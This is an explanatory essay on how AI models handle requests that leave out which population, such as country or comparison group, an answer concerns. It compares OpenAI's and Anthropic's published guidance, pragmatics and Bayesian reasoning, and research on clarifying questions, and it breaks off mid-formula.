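# What a model should assume when a request does not say which population it is about

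## What an unstated reference population is, and what developers tell models to do about it

A reference population is the group of people, places or cases for which an answer is true, typical or representative. The answer to "What is the legal drinking age?" depends on the country, and the answer to "How tall is a tall man?" depends on the place and generation. People often leave the population out when they type a request to a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, or to a model that draws pictures. They also leave it out when they talk to a neighbour, who can usually fill it in because he lives in the same country and can see who is asking. A model usually has less information about the person asking, and its users live all over the world.

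A request is underspecified when it leaves out information that the right answer depends on, such as a budget, a deadline or a population. A user who forgets to mention a deadline at least knows that there is one, but someone who asks about the drinking age may never have considered that it depends on the country. A model's default is what it does when neither the user nor the developer has said what to do.

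### Three requests that need a population

The drinking age is 21 in the United States, 20 in Japan and 18 in France. Germany allows beer and wine at 16 and spirits at 18, and in India each state sets its own rule, so the country alone does not always determine the answer. The answer "21" can be right for one user and wrong for another who typed the same words. The relevant population is the one the user means, which can differ from the one the user belongs to. For example, a novelist in Oslo may want the drinking age in Texas for a scene set in a bar there.

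Answering "Is this a good salary?" requires a comparison group. Suppose the salary is higher than those of 80% of full-time workers in the country, 45% of people in the same occupation, and 20% of people in that occupation in the capital, where the user lives. "Yes", "about average" and "no, rather low" are then all defensible answers based on correct statistics. Knowing more about the user helps less here than it does with the drinking age, because a model that has the user's job, city and employer on record still has to pick one of the three groups. The right choice depends on why the user is asking. Someone about to negotiate a raise probably wants the local figure for the occupation, while someone wondering how they have done compared with old schoolfriends probably wants the national comparison.

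The drinking age and salary questions are single-answer requests, meaning requests for one fact or judgement that changes with the population. "Write thirty chief executives" is a composition request, meaning one or more requests whose outputs together show a mix of people. The user will get thirty names, most likely with ages, genders and nationalities, and the list will have proportions whether or not anyone chose them. Those proportions could follow the base rate, which is how common a trait is in a given population, but the base rate depends on which population is used. The share of women among chief executives differs between countries, and between large listed companies and small firms, so a user who adds "make it realistic" still has not said which group the list should match.

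No fact about the world makes it a mistake to name one fictional chief executive Margaret or Kenji, so a single invented character can't be false in the way a factual answer can. Any fault lies in the mix of characters, which shows only over many outputs. Suppose 10% of some real group are women, and compare a model that makes 10% of its characters women with a model that makes 50% of them women. One male character is weak evidence of which model produced it, since the first model produces a man 90% of the time and the second does so half the time. Thirty men in a row are much stronger evidence, because the first model would produce such a run with probability 0.9³⁰, about 4%, and the second with probability 0.5³⁰, about one in a billion. Smaller differences take more outputs to detect. At a true rate of 10%, the standard error of the share of women among thirty characters is √(0.1 × 0.9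 / 30), or about 5.5 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 15%. With three hundred characters, it falls to about 1.7 points.

The thirty characters can come from one request, or from thirty users who each ask for one. The second case is harder for a model because it answers each user separately, without access to the other replies. If it writes the most common kind of chief executive every time, the result is thirty men, although women make up 10% of the group. Assuming the most likely case is reasonable for a question about the drinking age, but doing so for every character leaves out the minority.

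### Four policies

A model can infer which population the user means from the language of the request, the earlier conversation or stored memories, and answer for that group. It can ask the user a clarifying question before it answers. It can answer and tell the user which population it assumed. Or it can match real-world proportions, mostly for composition requests, so that its outputs taken together resemble some actual group.

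Models can combine these policies. A model that answers "It's 21 in the United States; tell me if you meant somewhere else" infers the country and states its assumption. A model could also ask which industry the thirty executives work in and then match that industry's proportions. Matching always requires one of the other policies, because someone has to pick the group to match.

A model that gives the drinking age as "21" and adds nothing has assumed the United States without saying so. A company that trains a model and writes no rule about populations still ends up with defaults, because the model will produce some country's drinking age and some mix of executives. Those defaults come from the training data and from the people who graded the answers, who probably didn't intend to set them.

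### OpenAI's rule: usually make an attempt

OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that make ChatGPT and Claude, have both published instructions relevant to the choice. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The 27 October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) has a section on uncertainty, assumptions and clarifying questions. The section begins by noting that a model rarely has full information about a user's intent or situation, and has to weigh the risk of acting on incomplete information against the drawbacks of asking for more.

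In the section's rough order of steps, the model should first try to fill the gap from context or from trusted sources, such as a file or a web search, and ask the user only if doubt remains. OpenAI notes that trivial questions waste people's time and that it may be better to make an assumption the user can correct. Unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious, or the request is too unclear to attempt, the model should typically "take a stab" at the task and say what further information would help. Where possible, it should ask and start work at the same time.

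The choice between guessing and asking can be written as a formula, though OpenAI doesn't give one. Let *p* be the probability that the model guesses the population correctly, *L* the harm to the user of an answer for the wrong population, and *c* the nuisance of a question. Guessing silently is better than asking when (1 − *p*)*L* < *c*. If the model guesses right 80% of the time and a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a question, asking is better, because the expected harm of guessing is 0.2 × 10*c*, or 2*c*. Stating the assumption doesn't change *p*, but it lowers *L*, because a user who meant Minnesota and reads "in New York" can spot the mismatch at once. If that lowers *L* from 10*c* to 3*c*, the expected harm falls to 0.6*c* and answering is better than asking. Much of the case for attempting an answer first depends on that reduction, which requires the user to read the stated assumption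 and know enough to object.

The section then gives examples, two of which concern requests that fit more than one place or group. In one, a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester. The approved reply lists colleges in Rochester, New York, and invites the user to say if they meant a different Rochester. A reply that only asks whether the user means New York or Minnesota counts as a violation. Besides delaying the answer, that question offers only two American cities, so a user in Rochester, England, would find neither option right. The approved reply is also wrong for that user, but it invites them to name a place the model had not thought of.

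In the other example, the user asks who is on the Giants' roster. That could mean the San Francisco baseball team, the New York American football team or the Yomiuri baseball team in Japan. This time the model should ask which one, or cover them all. If its memory records that the user is a San Francisco fan, it should give the San Francisco roster. Without such a record, giving that roster is a violation, which OpenAI labels as guessing without any context.

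OpenAI does not explain why the model should guess in the Rochester example but ask in the Giants one. The likelier reason is a difference in *p*. New York is a fairly safe guess for a question about colleges in Rochester, while none of the three Giants teams is so much likelier than the others. The consequences of an error probably don't explain the difference, since the rejected roster names its team and the user could see the mistake as quickly as with Rochester. If *p* is the reason, the examples cover a high value and a low one but not the values in between. A question in English about the drinking age, with no other clue, is one of these intermediate cases, because the United States is the likeliest single country but a great many people who write in English live elsewhere. The section gives no threshold for how likely the leading guess has to be.

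Another example involves a company's software that sends the model a program to translate and requires only code in return, where a clarifying question counts as a violation. In the approved reply, the model picks a runtime environment (the software in which the code will run) and records the choice in a code comment. Requests for large batches of invented people, such as patients for a teaching exercise, can also come from software, with nobody available to answer a question. The model can still state its assumption in the output if the format has a place for it.

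All of this has the lowest level of authority in the Spec, which OpenAI calls "guideline". Users and companies that build products on the model can override a guideline, even implicitly through context. A company that runs a tax helper for Canadians can therefore specify the population with one line of instructions, so the model rarely has to guess which population a user means.

### The October 2026 revision

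OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later updates to the Spec in December 2025, mainly about teenage users, and in August 2026, which among other things clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a larger revision built around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI added a subsection under that value on how conversations, memories and other contextual evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

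Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. By this account, a model that faces an ambiguous question should cover all the possibilities if it can and seek clarification as needed. This seems to favor a single best guess slightly less than the Rochester example did, although a paraphrase is weak evidence that the policy changed. Mowshowitz also quotes the new text's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI's concern there is paternalism, with regretted emails as an example, and the warning does not mention countries. Still, a model that assumes a country without saying so has also made a private decision, though a more minor one.

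The guidance on context points somewhat the other way. In Mowshowitz's summary, a model should use what it knows about a user without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of the request, and should use this knowledge silently or naturally where possible. Silence is pleasant when the inference is right, but it can hide a wrong one. For example, a user's stored memories may point to France when the user is now planning a trip to Chicago. If the model replies "18" without naming a country, the user has no hint that anything went wrong. Replying "18 in France" would reveal the assumption with only two more words.

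These documents describe intended behaviour, so what models actually assume has to be measured. OpenAI admits in the 2025 text that its production models do not yet fully reflect it, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade report on the revision, quotes the same admission about the revised text.

### Anthropic's rule: the most plausible interpretation

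In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and character that Anthropic wants Claude to have. They write that Anthropic generally favours good judgement over strict rules, which are more predictable and make violations easier to identify but often fail to anticipate every situation. Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026 and appears not to have replaced it since.

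Under Anthropic's guidance, Claude should always try to find the most plausible interpretation of what its principals want. The principals are Anthropic, the companies that build products on Claude, and the users. Claude should read a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for a word that means happy may want several options, whereas a user who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want new content. Claude should also avoid making too many of its own assumptions about what the user "really" wants, and it should ask for clarification in cases of "genuine ambiguity".

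In the same passage, Askell and colleagues say Claude should also attend to "background desiderata", which are implicit standards that a response should meet and that users might not mention even if asked to spell out their goals. Their example is a programmer who expects the answer in the programming language already in use. The country a request is about is often such a standard. A user in Lyon who asks about the drinking age expects the French one and would not think to list "French" among the requirements. A general question like "Could you tell me more about what you need?" may well fail to bring out the country, and a model can ask "Which country?" only if it has already noticed that the country matters.

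What Claude should do then depends on what "genuine ambiguity" means, which the passage does not define. If it means that two or more readings are about equally likely, Claude would ask for clarification about the Giants and answer about Rochester, as OpenAI wants its models to do. If it means that the request has several correct answers depending on facts Claude lacks, Claude would have to ask for clarification about every legal age and every salary. The first definition seems closer to the text, because Anthropic tells Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation. Under that definition, the two companies differ less on when a model should guess than on what it should do after guessing. OpenAI tells the model to state its assumption. Anthropic's passage covers inferring and asking, but not answering and naming the assumed population, which might often take the least effort.

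In Anthropic's constitution, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to treat a user as an adult member of the public unless something suggests otherwise, and they warn against unfounded conclusions about age from indirect or inconclusive information. The same passage gives no default for where the user lives.

### Invented people

Neither OpenAI's section on assumptions nor Anthropic's account of helpfulness gives demographic proportions for the people a model invents. Both concern what one user wants from one conversation, so a model could follow either in thirty conversations and still invent a man each time. Some other parts of the 2025 Model Spec are more relevant.

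The closest example, from OpenAI, is about a nurse. A user asks what questions to put to "my nurse" before a procedure. Under the heading "Avoid making unnecessary assumptions", OpenAI approves a reply that uses "your nurse" and treats one that uses "her" as a violation. Most nurses are women, so "her" would usually have been right, but OpenAI's rejection of it means that a high base rate does not by itself entitle a model to assume a trait. The example works because the reply can do without a gender and the nurse is a real person about whom the model could be mistaken. If a user asks for a short story about a nurse called by a first name, most readers will infer the character's gender from the name. Avoiding the assumption is then much harder, and the example gives no guidance on how often the nurse should be a man.

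OpenAI's rules on honesty do not settle which population a model should assume. In one example, the model may make up government statistics for a user who requests them for a satire, because the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. The same reasoning covers an invented chief executive, but it is less clear that it covers thirty of them. Someone who reads about all thirty in a set of business-school case studies may form a belief about who runs companies without having been told to expect satire.

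The Spec's section on objectivity has one instruction about proportions, and it applies to opinions. When a topic has several sides, OpenAI wants a model to give each view attention in proportion to its level of acceptance and the evidence for it. The instruction does not specify which population's acceptance counts. The evidence for a view is more or less the same everywhere, but its acceptance varies, so an answer about private gun ownership or arranged marriage would divide its space differently for readers in Texas, Norway and Rajasthan.

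## The case for inferring the population the user means

People who favour inference argue from ordinary conversation, where speakers leave out what they expect listeners to fill in. If someone in a bar in Lyon asks how old you have to be to drink, the barman will say "eighteen". If he asked "In which country?", he would seem to be joking. On this view, a model that fills in the country does what any competent listener does.

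### What speakers leave out

The philosopher Paul Grice gave an influential explanation of how hearers fill such gaps. He held that conversation is cooperative and that people expect one another to follow certain maxims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more, try to say what is true, be relevant and be clear. In one of Grice's examples, a driver mentions being low on gas and someone replies that there is a station around the corner. The reply doesn't mention whether the station is open, but it would be irrelevant if the station were shut, so the driver can assume the station is open.

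The maxim against giving too much information explains why leaving out the country can be a clue to which one the user means. The novelist in Oslo with a scene set in Texas can see that nobody would guess Texas, so they will usually name it. When users name no country, they probably mean the one a listener would think of first, which is usually their own. Users who have never considered that the age varies haven't left the country out on purpose, but they almost certainly mean their own too. In both cases, a listener with some idea of where the user is can infer the probable country.

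Grice's maxims apply to the reply as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they often conflict, for example when a speaker must either say less than the other person wants or say something without enough evidence. A model that quotes Indian nurses' pay because the request contains one British spelling is giving an informative answer without enough evidence. Grice's account therefore supports guessing the population only when there is decent evidence for the guess.

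A paper by Stanley and the philosopher Zoltán Gendler Szabó, reprinted in Stanley's *Language in Context* (2007), makes a stronger claim, about words such as "every". In their example, Lisa has bought some bottles for Max to fill with home-made beer. Max asks whether the bottles need emptying first, and Lisa replies, "Every bottle is empty." Max understands that she means every bottle she has just bought. Stanley and Szabó argue that the context supplies this set of bottles, which forms part of what the sentence states. They reject the explanation that Lisa's sentence contains words she didn't pronounce, such as "I just bought". They also reject the explanation that it states that every bottle in the universe is empty, and that Max replaces this absurdity with something sensible.

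They object to explanations that rely on unspoken words because too many phrases would fit. Lisa's sentence could equally contain "I recently purchased" or "you are looking for", and it is hard to see what in the context would select one phrase over the others. They also think the "universe" explanation has an obvious disadvantage, because it makes most ordinary sentences of this kind false when the people who use them judge them to be true.

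If Stanley and Szabó are right, the population is part of the question too. "What do nurses earn?" from someone who means British nurses is a question about British nurses, and American figures don't answer it, however accurate they are. But choosing a population is harder than choosing bottles. Lisa's candidate phrases all pick out the same bottles, so Max needn't decide between them, whereas "nurses in the National Health Service", "nurses in England" and "registered nurses in the UK" are different groups whose average pay may differ. Stanley and Szabó also set aside what makes one set of bottles the right one in a given context, so their argument supports the claim that there is something to infer but doesn't explain how a listener infers it.

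### How listeners choose a comparison group

Psychologists have studied how listeners infer the comparison group for adjectives like "warm" and "tall", which mean little without one. A 10°C day can be warm for winter but cool for the year. Tessler, Lopez-Brau and Goodman (2017), in *Warm (for winter)*, recruited 264 people in the United States to read short scenes. In one, Tanya, who lives in Maryland, steps outside in winter and tells a friend, "It's warm." Participants then chose the better paraphrase, either warm relative to other days in winter or warm relative to other days of the year.

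Participants preferred the narrower group overall. Tessler and colleagues had predicted this because temperatures vary less within a season than over a year, so "warm for winter" gives the listener a more precise idea of the temperature. The preference was stronger when the adjective went against expectation. In winter, "warm" suggested the narrower group more often than "cold" did, and in summer "cold" suggested it more often than "warm" did.

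Tessler and Goodman (2022), in *Warm (for Winter)*, ran a larger experiment in which people supplied the comparison group themselves. They recruited 837 participants, kept 750 and used 540 combinations of noun and adjective. A participant might read that John sees a basketball player and Mary says "They're tall", and then complete the sentence "They're tall relative to other ___". About 60% of the 26,317 usable answers named the narrow group, such as basketball players, and the rest named another group, usually a broader one such as people. Expectations again affected which group participants chose. They tended to interpret "tall", said of a basketball player, as tall for a person, and "short" as short for a basketball player.

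Tessler and Goodman describe the listener's reasoning with an equation:

L(*x*, *c* | *u*, *k*) ∝ S(*u* | *x*, *c*) · P(*x* | *k*) · P(*c* | *k*)

Here *u* is the remark ("They're tall"), *k* is what the listener already knows (the person plays basketball), *x* is the person's height and *c* is the comparison group. P(*x* | *k*) is the probability of each height for a basketball player. P(*c* | *k*) is the probability, before the remark, that a speaker has comparison group *c* in mind. S(*u* | *x*, *c*) is the probability that a speaker would choose to call someone of height *x* tall if the comparison group were *c*. A speaker comparing the person with people in general would call most basketball players tall, while a speaker comparing them with other players would say it only of an exceptionally tall player. A listener who hears "tall" therefore leans towards people in general. Tessler and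 Goodman also modelled a listener who considers only whether a statement is likely to be true and ignores why anyone would make it. That model predicts the opposite pattern, and the participants' answers contradicted it.

The term P(*c* | *k*) mattered a great deal. When Tessler and Goodman treated all comparison groups as equally likely in advance, their model explained about 14% of the variation between items. Allowing for how often people use each group's name raised this to 22%. Allowing instead for a preference for everyday categories, such as "dogs" over "animals", raised it to 71%, and allowing for both raised it to 77%. If the same holds for requests to a language model, inferring the right population depends largely on knowing which groups people usually compare things with. All the participants were in the United States, and these habits may differ between countries.

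The speakers in both experiments, Tanya and Mary, were fictional, so there was no fact about which group they meant. The results show that listeners infer an unstated group in systematic ways, but not how often they are right about a real speaker. The pattern still helps explain why people leave the group out. Tessler and Goodman suggest that speakers save effort by not naming it when they believe the listener will infer it correctly.

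People seldom ask what they already know. If an engineer who earns more than 80% of the country's workers asks "Is this a good salary?", they probably know it is high for the country, so it may make more sense to read the question as asking how it compares with other engineers' salaries.

### A worked example

The same kind of reasoning works for countries. Suppose a user asks what nurses typically earn and names no place. Let *g* be a candidate population and *e* the evidence in the request. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the user means *g*:

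P(*g* | *e*) = P(*e* | *g*) · P(*g*) / Σ P(*e* | *h*) · P(*h*)

The sum runs over all the candidates *h*. P(*g*) is the prior, the probability that the user means *g* before the model considers the evidence. P(*e* | *g*) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the user means *g*. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, the evidence is that the user uses British spelling.

| Country | Prior | Likelihood of British spelling | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
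|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.06 |
| United Kingdom | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.180 | 0.40 |
| India | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.240 | 0.54 |

The United States was the most likely country before considering the spelling, but British spelling nearly rules it out and leaves India and the UK fairly close. India is more likely than the UK because it has a higher prior, even though British spelling is slightly more common among users who mean the UK. A model that inferred the UK from the spelling alone would therefore pick the less likely of the two.

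India's lead is easy to reverse. Any further clue that is more than 4/3 times as likely from a user who means the UK as from one who means India would put the UK in front. To make the UK 95% likely against India, the clue would have to be about 25 times as likely. A mention of "Band 5", a grade on the National Health Service pay scale, might be that strong. Another British spelling would add little, because someone who writes "colour" will probably write "organise" too. A model that treated the two spellings as independent evidence would become too confident that the user means the UK.

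The prior should reflect which population people mean when they send this request to this product. A model that instead relies on how much of its training data is about each country will overrate countries that people write about a lot. For an app that a hospital in Kerala provides to its staff, the prior for India should be close to 1 before the user types anything.

### The clues a model may have

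Some languages identify the user's likely country much better than others. A question in Japanese probably concerns Japan, but Spanish is an official language in about twenty countries, and people write English almost everywhere. Audits such as *Location Not Found* (2026) use questions that name no place to test whether models treat language as a proxy for country. The proxy works badly for migrants and linguistic minorities. A Turkish speaker in Berlin who asks in Turkish about the minimum wage may well want the German figure.

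Spelling can distinguish American English from most other varieties, but those varieties are spelled much alike, and autocorrect can give anyone American spelling. Relying on how a user writes also risks stereotyping, because dialect and mistakes can suggest the user's schooling or ethnicity. A model that used such cues to choose a comparison group might tell a poor speller that a low wage is a good one.

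Currencies and local formats often narrow down the population further. An amount in lakhs (units of 100,000) suggests South Asia, whereas a dollar sign could come from the United States, Canada, Australia or Mexico, among others. Currency is among the less intrusive clues, since it usually belongs to the price or salary the user is asking about and reveals little else about them. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) planted similar clues in conversations, such as a thermometer from Fnac.com or a phone number in the French format, and compared these with conversations that had no clues and others in which the user named their country. As the paper's title indicates, a model can infer the context correctly and still not use it in the answer.

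Location data usually shows which country the user's device is in, unless the user has disguised their location. Some companies let developers pass a location to the model directly, and *Web search in Latin America* (2026), which compares language models with search engines, used that option where it existed. Users may not know that an app passes on their location. Precise coordinates can also reveal a visit to a clinic or a place of worship, but answering a question about the drinking age requires only the country, or at most the state.

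Stored memories can further narrow the population the user might mean, because they may include the user's job, employer and city. But if a family shares an account, the memories may describe someone else. They can also compromise privacy by bringing up a fact in a different setting from the one where the user mentioned it. For example, someone who once asked for help with an asylum claim may not want a later answer to assume their country of origin when colleagues can see the screen.

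A developer's instructions can specify the population for an entire product without any personal data, as with the tax helper for Canadians. But they describe the customer the developer expects, so a recent immigrant who asks the tax helper about a pension from India could get an answer that applies only to Canadian pensions.

### Where the user is and who the user is

Most of these clues concern the user's location or background, which a model can easily confuse. *Web search in Latin America* separates location from language by defining four kinds of user. A local is in the Latin American country and writes in its language, while a tourist is there but writes in English. A diaspora user writes in that country's language from the United States, and a foreigner writes in English from the United States.

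Which clue best identifies the population depends on the question. An English-speaking tourist in Lima who asks about the drinking age needs Peru's, because the law applies to everyone there. If a Peruvian in Miami asks in Spanish what nurses earn, location and language suggest different countries, and the user could be considering a job in either one. The model doesn't need to know the user's ethnicity to answer either question.

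Some answers depend on who the user is. Whether a traveller needs a visa depends on citizenship, and the normal range for some blood tests depends on age and sex. A name is a poor basis for guessing these traits, since people can get a name through ancestry, marriage or adoption.

The difficult cases arise when a personal trait is some evidence of which population the user means. Suppose a user in Leeds called Priya asks what nurses earn. People with family in India probably ask about Indian pay a little more often than their neighbours do, so by Bayes' rule her name would slightly raise the probability that she means India. But her location is much stronger evidence that she means the UK, and wrongly assuming India would be worse than wrongly assuming the UK. If a nurse who has always lived in Leeds gets a figure in rupees, she may reasonably conclude that the model took her for a foreigner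 because of her name. Ignoring names makes the model's guesses slightly less accurate, but it avoids repeatedly insulting the same people.

### How well models fill gaps

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides general evidence on how models fill gaps in the instructions that software developers write. The researchers collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Their prompts stated half of a task's requirements, and they checked whether the outputs also met the other half. They counted a requirement as guessed if at least 98% of outputs met it without an instruction.

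By that strict standard, the models guessed 41.1% of unstated requirements. The rate was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, and 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning travellers about the weather. Yang and colleagues did not test populations, but an unstated population is more like a conditional requirement, because the right country changes from one user to the next. A company can train a model to open with a summary because that suits most readers. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and the reasoning model o3-mini did somewhat better than the others, at 44.7%.

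The guesses were also unstable. Success varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt for unstated requirements as for stated ones. When a newer version replaced a model, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost double the share for stated ones. After one update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. If guesses about countries are similarly unstable, the same question could bring American figures in May and British ones in August, without notice to the user.

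Requiring people to specify everything can make models less reliable at following what they specify. Yang and colleagues found that models met single requirements 98.7% of the time, but when a prompt listed 19, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. If a model can guess the rest sensibly, a developer can keep the list short. This matters less for someone asking one question, since adding "in India" is unlikely to overload a model.

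Older models often failed to detect that information was missing. *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle, 2024) paired 2,123 incomplete or ambiguous sentences, such as "Don't spend too much", with more specific versions. The best model, Mistral 7B, correctly identified the vaguer sentence 74% of the time. But when the models had to interpret the vague sentences, they settled on default readings with little sign of uncertainty.

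Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on a game in which a model builds structures from coloured blocks. Some instructions leave out a colour or a number, and the natural inference is that the new blocks should match the last ones. With a speaker called Pragmatic Pia, this inference was always right, and the models made it in 89% to 98% of cases. With another speaker, Literal Lisa, it was right for only 4 of 12 incomplete instructions. The models saw the intended structure after each round, so they could learn not to assume a match when Lisa left something out.

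The models did learn to some extent. When they rated their confidence on a four-point scale, GPT-5.1's ratings were 0.6 points lower for Lisa's incomplete instructions than for Pia's. The difference was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. In another version of the game, the models could ask a question. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. With Pia, guessing earns 10 points and asking first earns 5. With Lisa, always drawing the usual inference loses 3.3 points per incomplete instruction on average, while asking first still earns 5, so the best strategy is to always question Lisa and never question Pia.

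None of the models played that way. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions and built 73.1% of the structures correctly. Gemini asked each speaker about 12 questions and scored 85.6%. Claude asked Pia 8.5 questions on average and Lisa 9.5, and scored 89.4%. In an earlier version of the task, where nobody answered questions, the people who asked any did so more often with Lisa (37.1% of trials) than with Pia (27.5%).

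Lisa resembles a user whose clues don't have their usual meaning, such as an American who picked up British spelling during years in Mumbai and still wants American figures. After two corrections from that user, a good listener would stop relying on the spelling. Bila and colleagues' findings suggest that a model from 2025 might become less confident without changing when it asks the user a question. The speakers in their study were deliberately simple, and newer models may adapt better.

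### Users who do not fit the pattern

A common objection is that inference serves the majority and fails everyone else. This can happen in the invented example about nurses' pay, where 500 of 1,000 users mean the United States, 300 mean India and 200 mean the UK. A model that always answers for the United States is right for 500 users. If it instead infers the most likely country from spelling, it answers for India when the spelling is British and for the United States otherwise. It is then right for 715 users, 475 who mean the United States and 240 who mean India, but wrong for all 200 who mean the UK.

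Defenders of inference can reply that ignoring the spelling would not have helped those 200 users and would also have failed all 300 who mean India. They can add that better clues reduce failures. Suppose 60% of users who mean the UK, and nobody else, mention the National Health Service or use a pound sign. The model can then answer those 120 users correctly, which brings the total to 835.

Better inference reduces the number of people the model fails, but it leaves the remaining 80 worse off in one respect, because the model is more confident in its mistakes about them. Among users with British spelling who give neither clue, 240 mean India, 72 mean the UK and 25 mean the United States. The probability of India for this group is 71%, up from 54%, because the absence of a British clue is now evidence against the UK. The 80 can add "in the UK" to the question, but they have to notice the problem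 first, and the same people have to make the effort each time. A developer who looks only at average accuracy won't see this, so the objection is a good reason to measure accuracy separately for each population.

The objection has less force against a model that uses the probabilities but doesn't always assume the most likely country. If spelling is the only clue, India at 54% and the UK at 40% are close enough that the model could give figures for both countries in one sentence. That reply would include the right country for 420 of the 445 users with British spelling, compared with 240 for an answer about India alone.

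## The case for asking the user

A user who asks what nurses earn usually knows which country they mean, while the model has to infer it from clues. In the invented example of 1,000 such users, a model that used spelling, pound signs and mentions of the National Health Service answered 835 correctly. If it asked everyone "Which country?", it could answer all 1,000 correctly. If it asked only the 337 users who use British spelling and give no other clue, it would answer 932 correctly. Those it helped would include 72 of the 80 people who meant the UK but had received a wrong answer. The other eight use American spelling, so the model would not ask them.

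Asking "Which country?" takes two words, and the user can usually answer in one. If the model guesses wrong instead, it might write several paragraphs on pay scales, overtime and pensions in another country. The user then has to read enough of them to see that they are useless, and ask again.

On the other hand, 240 of the 337 meant India and would have received Indian figures anyway. The model asks roughly 3.5 questions for every answer it corrects, and it asks only people who use British spelling. Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong answer is and how annoying a question is.

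### When a question is worth its cost

Decision theorists measure the benefit of a question by its expected value of perfect information. This is the result a decision-maker can expect after learning the truth, minus the result they can expect from their best decision without it. If the user's reply settles the population, the question is worth the whole expected harm of guessing, which is the chance of a wrong guess (1 − *p*) times the harm of a wrong answer (*L*). The model should ask when this exceeds the nuisance of the question (*c*), which reverses the earlier condition for guessing:

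(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*

When a user with British spelling asked about nurses' pay, the best guess was that they meant India, with a probability of 0.54. Suppose asking the user a question carries a penalty of 2. For a nurse deciding whether to accept a job, a wrong answer might carry a penalty of 10, so guessing has an expected penalty of 0.46 × 10, or 4.6, and asking is better. For someone settling an argument, the penalty for a wrong answer might be only 3, so guessing has an expected penalty of about 1.4, and answering without asking is better. The two options are equal when the penalty for a wrong answer is about 4.3.

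Asking which population the user means achieves nothing if the answer is the same for all the possible ones. Suppose a user asking about the drinking age could equally well mean France, Spain or Australia. The model has only a one in three chance of naming the right country, but it doesn't need to ask because the age is 18 in all three. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) includes the general principle that information has no positive value if it changes neither the model's beliefs nor the value of what it does next.

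The wording of the question matters too. Asking "Do you mean the United States?" is worth only 0.6 to the nurse with the job offer, because 94% of the time the answer is "no" and the model still has to choose between India and the UK. Asking "Do you mean India?" is worth 4.0, because the UK is a good guess after a "no". Asking "Which country?" is worth the full 4.6 and is no harder to answer.

Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, were early to apply this idea to clarifying questions. In their example, someone on a help forum for the Ubuntu operating system wants to configure environment variables. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question. Asking about the wifi card is useless, and asking whether the user has one particular version will probably get an unhelpful "no". Their model scored each candidate question by how useful the post would be with a reply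 added, averaged over the possible replies and weighted by their probability.

Rao and Daumé trained a model to rank clarifying questions by expected value, using about 62,000 forum posts that had received such a question. They then compared its rankings with experts' choices on 500 other posts. In 27.7% of cases, the model's top question was one that an expert had called the best, compared with 25.2% for a similar neural network without the expected-value calculation and 17.5% for random ranking. The advantage over other neural networks disappeared when Rao and Daumé removed the question that someone had really asked from the candidates. Their model also chose only which question to ask, not whether to ask one. To decide whether to ask, a model also has to estimate how well it could do by answering immediately.

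In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had 125 participants respond to questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" Participants more often asked about preferences when there were many drinks and no hint of what the customer liked, and more often listed every drink when there were few. A model could do the same with countries. If only India and the UK are plausible, it could give both figures, and if there are twenty plausible countries, it could ask which one the user means.

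In a second experiment, participants rated how likely they were to ask before carrying out an instruction such as fetching a pot from "the cabinet". Their ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by about 20 points when there were two possible actions instead of one, but adding a third made almost no difference. The formula predicts a further increase, because a third equally likely cabinet raises the chance of a wrong guess from a half to two thirds. Ratings rose by only about 4.5 points when mistakes were more serious. The participants apparently asked as soon as there was any real doubt, and gave less weight to how much doubt there was or how serious a mistake would be.

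### Zhang and Choi's three steps

To use the rule, a model needs to estimate its uncertainty about what the user means. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, divided the task into three steps: decide whether to clarify, ask the question, and answer using the reply. In their example, a user asks who won the US Open. A model that answers immediately names Novak Djokovic, but one that first asks which event learns that the user means the women's singles and names Coco Gauff.

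Zhang and Choi concentrated on the first step, which involves more than detecting ambiguity. Many ambiguous requests don't need a question because one reading is much more likely than the others. "She's from Boston," for example, rarely refers to Boston, Georgia. A question is also of little use if the model still couldn't answer after the reply, as when the user means India and the model has no information about nurses' pay there. A request is worth clarifying if its meaning is unclear but the model could answer correctly once the user explained it.

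Their method, INTENT-SIM, looks for such requests by simulating the conversation. The model writes a clarifying question and then plays the user, producing ten replies. A second model groups the replies that mean the same thing. The share of replies in each group serves as the probability of that meaning, and the method calculates the entropy of these probabilities:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

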